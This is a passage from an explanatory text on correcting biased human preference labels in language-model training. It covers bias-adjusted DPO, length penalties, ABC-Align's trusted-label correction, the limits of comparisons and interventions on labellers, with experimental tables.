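| Bias-Adjusted DPO, both attributes declared | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Bias-Adjusted DPO, only gender declared | 0.84 | 0.99 |

When both attributes were declared, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, across this model and one with 8 billion parameters. Its estimates of each labeller's bias correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 and 0.98. But the simulated labellers followed exactly the rule that the method assumes, so this test shows only that the method works when its human model is correct.

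In the last row, which reports a single run, gender was declared but race was not. The bias towards Black names stayed in the policy in full. The correction for gender removed only 28% of the gender shift, because the policy concentrated on the names of Black women and so kept both biases.

The test with real people used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 labellers made 30,847 choices between responses. Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. When a comparison included a long response, labellers chose it 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Bias-Adjusted DPO removed 45% to 51% of that increase. It also removed about half of the increase for the larger model.

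Nobody knows how much of the increase was an error. To check whether the policy had learned the labellers' taste for length, Ferrara and colleagues measured how well its implied rewards predicted labels kept out of training. Under DPO, the small model's predictions were 13 percentage points more accurate when one answer was long than when the lengths were similar, a sign that it had learned this taste. With the bias term, the difference was between 0 and 2 points. A fixed penalty on length removed more of the increase, 77%, but pushed the difference to −4 points, which suggests it had overcorrected. These checks don't show whether the policy's answers are now the length that readers need.

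The fixed penalty gave a second example of optimization pressure moving to an undeclared attribute. At the strength its inventors recommend, it cut answers to 138 tokens, but a larger share of answers had headings, lists or other formatting than under DPO.

Developers can repair a trained policy without any labels if the attribute, unlike length, has an obvious target. Ferrara and colleagues took the DPO policy with the skewed signatures, had it answer about 3,000 new prompts, and made two copies of each answer that differed only in the gender or race signalled by the name. They trained on each pair in both orders, replacing θ_k in the loss with a fixed offset. After they calibrated the offset, the probabilities of women's and Black names fell to 0.50 and 0.47.

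### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

If trusted and biased labellers have judged the same pairs, researchers can use the difference between their choices (35 percentage points in the two-answer example) to correct the rest of the data, even if nobody has noticed that length is the cause of the bias.

Applying such a correction in full can add so much noise that discarding the biased labels would be better. With 50 trusted labels and independent errors in the two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, compared with 6 points when using the trusted labels alone.

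Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, adjust the strength of the correction during training. They had in mind cheap labels from a language model, the teacher, but the mathematics is the same for biased people. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters. ABC-Align combines three of them:

g = t + a(h − t) + b(T − t)

Here h is the gradient from the trusted labels, t is the gradient from the teacher's labels on the same pairs, and T is the gradient from the teacher's labels on a much larger set. The term h − t estimates the teacher's bias. A fraction 1 − a of that bias remains after the correction, so a = 1 removes it completely, while b affects only the noise. With a = 0 and b = 1, training uses only the teacher's labels.

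If B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of trusted labels and the larger set is unlimited, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the part of the noise in the trusted gradients that the teacher's gradients cannot predict. For B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the best a is 0.33 with 50 trusted labels and 0.91 with 1,000. A small trusted set thus justifies only a partial correction, and accepting some of the bias is the price of less noise.

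Frankel and colleagues' experiments mostly used teachers whose labels were flipped at random. One test used smaller reward models as teachers, which disagreed with the human labels mostly on style, such as wordiness and formatting. Only 5% of the pairs had trusted labels. The table shows how often the resulting reward model agreed with human labels on new pairs.

| Teacher's agreement with human labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction (a = 1) | ABC-Align |
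|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels did harm once the teacher was poor, and ABC-Align came first in every row. The size of its advantage is less certain. It did better with the second-best teacher than with the best one, and it gained 5 points from a teacher that agreed with people no more often than chance. The figures have no error margins, so differences of a few points may be partly random.

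All these tests used the human labels in the dataset as the ground truth. If the trusted labellers like long answers as much as everyone else does, the correction leaves that preference in place. They also have to judge a representative sample of the pairs, because the method applies the bias it measures in that sample to the rest.

### Why comparisons cannot replace every true label

Trusted labels are expensive, so developers might hope to replace them with more comparisons. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Labels or Preferences?* for a related problem, estimating a fact about a population on a fixed budget. In one application, they wanted to measure how hedged language relates to the politeness of online requests. Two language models guessed each request's politeness score. The researchers could pay a low price for a person's judgement of which guess was closer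 to the true score, or a higher price for the true score itself.

They found that unless true scores make up a non-negligible share of the data, the estimate does not converge to the right answer, however many comparisons the researchers collect. Suppose the models predict scores of 2 and 4, and the person says that 4 is closer. The true score is then above 3, but it could be 3.1 or 9. If the models' predictions are too low for every request, even perfect comparisons will only identify the better of two low predictions.

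Dong and colleagues assumed that the comparisons contain no mistakes, so human error does not explain why true scores are needed. Their theorem covers statistical estimates and does not directly apply to training a policy, where a correct ranking of responses may be enough. It is still a reason to doubt that relative judgments can set an absolute level, however many are collected. Whether comparisons are worth buying depends on how much they add for their price.

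### Changing how labellers judge

Developers who have not yet collected their labels can try to change the labellers' behaviour instead of the loss. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in three studies with human participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They targeted the mismatch between partial return and regret, the two accounts of what people compare when they watch short clips. They tried to influence how participants chose between clips, but not what participants wanted.

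One study showed participants the quantity that the assumed model uses, such as each clip's regret. Another trained participants to judge by a particular model, and a third changed the wording of the question. All three interventions had statistically significant effects on how closely choices followed the intended model.

Training people to judge more as the learner assumes they do helps only if the resulting labels contain the information the learner needs. If the learner assumes partial return, training people to judge by partial return would remove the mismatch, but in the earlier example of the walker and her goal, the labels would then contain no information about which way to walk. In that case, it would be better to train people to judge by regret.

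The interventions also differ in where developers can use them. Displaying the regret of a clip requires the reward function that training is meant to learn, so it is practical only in tasks built for research or training. Teaching people on such tasks and then collecting labels on other tasks is more realistic, provided people apply what they learned. Changing the question labellers are asked takes little effort. None of the three interventions was designed to correct a preference such as the one for long answers, and a labeller who follows the assumed rule perfectly can still overvalue length.

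### What each repair needs

| Repair | What developers must supply | Error it can remove | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust losses and reliability weights | A flip rate, or labels that are mostly sound | Random flips | Language models trained on randomly flipped labels |
| A β for each comparison | A judge that recognises biased choices, and known answers to tune it | Biased choices, if enough correct labels remain | Simulated labels on questions with known answers |
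| A bias term | The attribute, and a decision about what it is worth | A shared liking for that attribute | Planted biases, and real labels with no known right length |
| A trusted set | Sound labels on a representative sample | Any consistent difference from the trusted labels | Language-model teachers, mostly with random flips |
| Changing the labellers | Control over how people give labels | A mismatch with the assumed human model | Three studies with human participants |

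Developers can combine these repairs. For example, they could use trusted labels to set the level that a bias term leaves open, but this would take many labels. With 100 trusted labels on pairs like A and B, the standard error of the estimated true gap, and so of the estimated bias, is about 0.23. At a penalty weight λ of 0.1, an error of that size changes the trained policy's odds of giving the longer answer by a factor of about 10. Reducing that factor to 2 would take roughly 1,060 trusted labels.
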